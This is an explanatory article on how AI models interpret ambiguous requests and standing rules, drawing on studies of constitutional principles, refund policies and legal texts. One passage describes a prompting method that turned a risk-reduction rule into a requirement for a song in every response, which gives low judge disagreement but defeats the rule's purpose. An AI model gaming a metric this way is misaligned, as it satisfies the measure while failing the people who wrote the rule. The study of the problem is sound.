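For the edit, stating the assumption loses the least time on average, and it would still beat asking if the two readings were equally likely. The benefit depends on the user reading the statement, but even if half of users ignored it, the expected loss would be 0.35 minutes, slightly less than for acting silently. For the deletion, the statement comes too late to help. OpenAI's guidelines similarly allow visible assumptions in advice but favor asking before an order.

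Listing the readings works best for requests for information, such as the question about the first Harry Potter film. But the list grows quickly in longer tasks. If a search has three unclear steps with two candidates each, there are eight possible answers, and asking a question early would avoid most of the work of finding them.

Listing also requires the model to find every reading, which current models often fail to do with database requests. An open question, such as "Which backups should I delete?", may get the right answer even if the model has thought of only one reading. None of these experiments compared all three responses with real users, so their actual drawbacks are unknown.

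An agent can also reduce L, the time lost to a wrong reading. If it moves the backups to a folder that it empties after a week, a user who notices the mistake within that week loses only a few minutes. When L is four minutes instead of 480, a model that is 90 percent sure no longer needs to ask.

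## What happens when models interpret ambiguous written rules?

When a model misreads a standing rule, the mistake affects every case the rule covers, not just one task as it would with a single request. The person who wrote the rule is also often not there to ask.

### One rule, many cases

Suppose a shop uses a model to handle complaints, and the shop's policy includes the rule "Get a manager's approval for refunds and discounts over $100". "Over $100" may modify both nouns or only "discounts". On the second reading, every refund needs approval, however small.

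| Case | "Over $100" modifies both | "Over $100" modifies only "discounts" |
|---|---|---|
| $150 refund | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| $150 discount | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| $40 discount | No approval | No approval |
| $40 refund | No approval | Needs approval |

The two readings differ only for small refunds, so a manager who checks a few large ones will find nothing wrong. If the model always applies the limit to both, it will pay every small refund without approval. After a few hundred of these, the shop in effect has a rule that small refunds need no approval, although nobody decided that. New staff may then learn the rule from the records. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "interpretive lock-in" and argue that the question becomes harder to reopen once routines depend on the answer.

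A model that switches between readings can handle identical requests differently. If it applies the limit to both nouns 70 percent of the time, two customers with identical small refunds have a 42 percent chance of getting different outcomes (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

A standing rule also strengthens the case for asking. If the readings differ in N future cases, the model should ask when

(1 − p) × N × L > c

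Suppose a model is 90 percent sure that its most likely reading of a refund rule is right (p = 0.9), each wrong decision wastes 2 minutes (L = 2), and finding the rule's author takes 10 minutes (c = 10). Asking is worthwhile only if the model has more than 50 small refunds to decide, assuming nobody would notice the mistake in the meantime.

### Five models, the same principles

The guidelines developers write for their models are standing rules too. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises responses using written principles, then judges which of two responses follows a principle better. Training uses these judgments, so how the judging model interprets a principle affects how the trained model behaves.

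*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistently models apply written principles. The researchers rewrote 56 of Anthropic's principles as rules beginning "Your response must". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, then judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations followed the rules.

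For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most often, in 94 percent of conversations, on a rule that responses must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination.

A conversation counts as a disagreement if even one of the five models dissents, but many of the splits were closer than four to one. The average entropy for the equality rule was 0.81 bits. A four-to-one vote has an entropy of 0.72 bits and a three-to-two vote has 0.97, so the models must have split three to two in roughly half of all the conversations.

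Some of this disagreement may come from how the researchers rewrote the principles. The originals are for choosing the better of two responses, while the rewritten rules set a requirement for every response. A soup recipe neither clearly recognises a right to equality nor denies one. One model might label the recipe a violation of the rule, and another might label it compliant because equality is irrelevant to soup. The rule is underspecified because it lacks a condition for when it applies.

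### Ambiguity, vagueness and values

Entropy measures how much judges disagree but not why. Small changes to the refund rule show three possible causes.

| What needs approval | Why judges might disagree | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Refunds and discounts over $100" | They group the words differently (ambiguity) | The author says which grouping they meant |
| "Large refunds" | They draw the line at different amounts (vagueness) | The author sets an amount |
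| "Refunds the customer doesn't deserve" | They have different ideas of what is fair (values) | The shop decides what it considers fair |

One way to test whether a rule is ambiguous is to reword it so that it has only one reading, then see whether judges agree. Suppose they disagree about whether a rule on "refunds and discounts over $100" covers a $40 refund. If they agree once the rule says "all refunds, and discounts over $100", they had disagreed about whether "over $100" applied to refunds. Agreement among AmbiEnt's crowdworkers rose sharply when ambiguous sentences were reworded this way. Rewording wouldn't help two judges who disagree about what a customer deserves.

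He and colleagues didn't separate the causes in this way. Most of their rules rely on vague or contested terms, such as "caution" or "humanity's benefit", so we can learn little from their results about how often models would disagree over attachment or scope.

The two groups also disagree about what to do. He and colleagues want to reduce disagreement over how to read a rule because it makes models' behaviour unpredictable. They accept that lawmakers sometimes leave wording open to win support or to allow for changing circumstances, but say courts have safeguards, such as appeals and precedent, that AI training lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that disagreement over "humanity's benefit" reflects reasonable differences in values. If all five models had agreed, they argue, the result might be more troubling because it would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

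That objection is strongest for value-laden rules. The refund rule probably had one intended reading, and the shop just needs to find out which.

### Telling models how to read a rule

He and colleagues tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. The first was to add to the prompt one of twelve methods of interpretation, adapted from American legal conventions. For example, "Narrow" means reading the words in their ordinary sense, while "Broad" means reading the rule in light of its purpose. The table gives the average entropy in bits, measured on 5,000 conversations, for the five rules that had caused the most disagreement.

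| What the rule requires | No method | Narrow | Broad | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

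Most methods reduced disagreement, but none eliminated it, and the best method varied by rule. The last column somewhat overstates the improvement because it shows the best method as chosen after the results were known.

A method can even increase disagreement, as Broad did slightly for the rule about human control. Allowing fewer methods can raise the entropy, although He et al. argue that in theory it can't. If ten methods lead to "yes" and two to "no", the entropy is 0.65 bits, but allowing only one method from each side raises it to 1 bit.

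Models also tended to favor one method when the prompt didn't specify any. When Narrow and Broad led to opposite judgments, all five models' answers matched Broad more often on average, though the pattern varied by rule.

A grammar-based method wouldn't settle what the refund rule means, since grammar allows both groupings. The shop would need its own convention, such as applying a condition at the end of a list to every item.

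### Rewriting the rule

The second remedy was to have a small model rewrite five other rules. To measure disagreement, He and colleagues had a single Qwen model judge each response twelve times, once with each method. They trained the rewriting model with the reward

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original text

With the new rules, average entropy on 5,000 new conversations fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 bits to less than 0.1 bits for all five rules. But the twelve judges were the same model with different prompts, so different models might still disagree about the new rules.

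One revision removed disagreement about a rule by dropping a requirement. The original said that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the new version says that they must not "promote or condone" them. A soup recipe clearly complies with the new version, but it arguably violates the original because it doesn't oppose torture. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions nevertheless saw no substantial change in meaning.

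Another approach, which used prompts instead of training, turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every response include a song or rhyme promoting safe behaviour. Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, so a rule can have low entropy without serving its original purpose.

The refund rule has the same problem on a smaller scale. "Refunds over $100 and discounts over $100" and "all refunds, and discounts over $100" are both clear and close to the original wording, so the reward can't be used to tell which one the shop meant. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a match with the author's intent.

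### Asking models what legal texts mean

American courts often interpret a legal text by its ordinary meaning, the way ordinary speakers would understand it. In one insurance dispute, the question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models about the word, reasoning that their training text covers a huge range of everyday usage.

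In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 invented insurance claims. One claim depends on whether a GPS device is a car "accessory". Such questions are mostly about the boundary of a word's meaning, so they involve vagueness more than sentence structure. The researchers asked about each claim in nine ways, from "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" to whether the model disagrees that John is *not* covered.

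The wording often changed the judgment. All nine wordings produced the same judgment in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and claim. The share of claims that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged to be covered changed by 46 percentage points when "not" was added to the statement it was asked about.

These figures understate how consistent GPT-4, the best model, was. Its nine answers all agreed on only 5 of the 138 claims, but at least seven agreed on 125. Across all the models, two-thirds of the minority answers came from four of the wordings, three of which contained "disagree" or "not". A model may have answered differently because it misread a double negative, not because it interpreted the policy differently. Even without those four wordings, the models' answers were unanimous only a third of the time.

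The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 people, about 30 per claim. GPT-4 did best, matching the majority on 83 percent of claims with the plainest wording. That figure is generous because the researchers used the people's answers to set GPT-4's cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". Always answering "covered" would have scored 61 percent. One of GPT-4's clearest mistakes involved a policy that covered a "flow of water" and a cracked bathtub that leaked paint. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 percent of people thought the policy applied.

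Most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond general text. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly stable answers across wordings, but that these still didn't match people's answers well.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in 500 questions based on real cases. The models sometimes changed their answers to the same question, even when the wording was identical and the temperature was 0. However, answering these questions takes much more than reading one sentence.

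Kruse (2026) reports a more favourable result. GPT-4o played each of the 2,835 participants in an earlier survey about the word "vehicle", and its answers did not differ significantly from the real ones. The study covers only one word, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the answers match. But unlike a single verdict, a simulated survey can show that people are divided. If simulated staff split 60 to 40 over the refund rule, the shop would know to clarify it.

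### When every model picks the same reading

If every model reads the refund rule the same way, customers get equal treatment and staff can predict the outcome. But the shop may never find out that the rule can be read another way.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded 15 answers from Thai bar exams. Where the grading regulation did not address a point, two examiners followed one reading and the third followed another. Both readings were coherent, but 22 of the models gave scores in or near the range of the first two examiners. The study warns that choosing a model for its agreement with the examiners would build in the majority's reading, which only two examiners held.

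Models may also agree because they rely on what rules of that type usually say. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested whether models could work out missing contract terms. When models had only a contract's title, their answers seemed to follow general expectations about such contracts, and accuracy on an unusual artist's contract fell to barely above chance. The study tested missing terms rather than ambiguous ones, but the same reliance on expectations could affect how models read the refund rule. If most shops let staff approve small refunds, models may assume that this shop does too, even if it wrote the rule to stop refund fraud.

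Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation procedure in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who write the policy, who can then clarify it.

Paraphrases of the refund rule might all keep the model's default reading, so the shop would do better to have the model check each case under both readings. The model would then ask a manager about the first $40 refund. Once the manager had added the answer to the rule, the model could handle later small refunds without asking what the rule means.
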